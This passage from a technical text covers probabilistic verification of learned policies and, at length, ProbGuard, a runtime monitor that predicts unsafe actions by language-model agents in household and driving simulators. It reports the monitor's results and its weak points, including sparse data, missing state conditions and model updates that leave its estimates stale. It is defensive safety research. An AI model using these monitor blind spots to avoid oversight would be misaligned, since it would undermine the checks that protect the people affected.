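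Freeway shows how checking a policy differs from synthesising one. If the owner required the player to cross with probability at least 0.9, the trained policy would fail the check because its probability of crossing is 0.70. The engineer would then have to retrain the network and check it again, without knowing from the check whether a better policy exists. A search over all policies finds one that always crosses. However, synthesis for full PCTL is undecidable, whereas a standard algorithm can check any PCTL formula for a fixed policy.

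This kind of check would have suited the York flag-collection task, whose concrete MDP has fewer states than Crazy Climber. The team estimated each learned policy's chance of success from 10,000 missions, but a model checker could have computed it exactly. The three-robot version has 820 million states, which would take about 300 days to check at Crazy Climber's rate of about 31 states per second, although a trained policy would reach only some of those states.

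Gross and Spieker require discrete states and actions and a policy without memory. For continuous states, the finite abstractions of Bacci and Parker, described earlier, give an upper bound on the probability of failure. The first of their two methods can also identify safe regions of starting states. It computes a bound for each region and accepts the region if the bound is below the owner's limit. A rejected region may still be safe, because the bound can be too high.

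### Predicting unsafe behaviour by language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a model such as GPT to choose its actions, for example in a simulated household. Its choices can depend on everything it has read and done so far, so an exact Markov model would be enormous. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no conditions taken from a safety rule.

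Suppose the agent must not leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. The conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time has run out. These three conditions give at most eight symbolic states. The engineer removes impossible combinations and decides which states count as unsafe.

The software records runs of the agent and counts the transitions between symbolic states. In one example, 31 of 184 steps from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of about 0.17. A transition that never occurred may still be possible, so the software adds 1 to the count of every transition that the engineer considers possible. With three such transitions from this state, one that never occurred would have a probability of 1/187, or about 0.005.

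While the agent works, the monitor looks up the value of P=? [G ¬unsafe] for the current symbolic state, the probability of staying safe from that state on. If this probability is below a chosen threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions. PRISM can compute the values in advance, so each check takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 symbolic states.

The resulting Markov chain describes how one particular agent behaves, so it contains no choices. It can be used to predict danger but, unlike an AMDP, it cannot be used to find a safer policy.

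#### Results in a simulated household

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They recorded 30 runs per task to estimate the probabilities. The table's last column gives the unsafe share that would remain if the monitor ended the same number of runs at random. This assumes that every unmonitored run is either unsafe or completed, since those two shares add up to 100 per cent.

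| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 31.7% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 25.4% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 10.4% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 5.3% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 25.1% |

The predictions are better than chance, but much of the safety gained by stopping runs comes from ending most of them, including many that would have succeeded. The warning is more useful because it reduces the share of unsafe runs by about two thirds and keeps four fifths of the completed tasks.

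#### Warnings in a driving simulator

The same monitor works with agents that do not use a language model. Wang and colleagues connected it to Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Some traffic laws have time limits, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light. To track these limits, the monitor adds a 100-step countdown to the symbolic state, and a violation occurs if the countdown ends without the required response.

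In all seven scenarios that ended in a violation, the monitor gave a warning first. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in the safe test runs, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The earliest came 15.8 seconds before. With a threshold of 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before the violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

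#### When the estimates stop being valid

Thirty runs are too few to estimate probabilities precisely. If three of 30 visits to a state lead to an unsafe outcome, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk is about 0.02 to 0.27. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee with an error of at most 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs in the household domain. Their experiments therefore test whether the monitor is useful in practice, but they don't guarantee the accuracy of its estimates.

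More runs would not correct a poor choice of conditions, because the estimate assumes that the future depends only on the current symbolic state. For example, an agent may be more likely to forget the stove after being interrupted twice. If the conditions do not record interruptions, the monitor gives the same probability before and after them.

The estimates also describe the recorded agent and task, and the monitor does not update them during use. A new language model, different instructions or an additional tool can change how often the agent takes each transition. If an update doubled a state's risk from 0.1 to 0.2, the monitor would still report a 0.9 probability of staying safe, and an engineer would need about 80 new visits to that state to detect the change reliably. Warnings can also make the estimates less accurate, because the recorded agent received none and a warned agent may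 behave differently.
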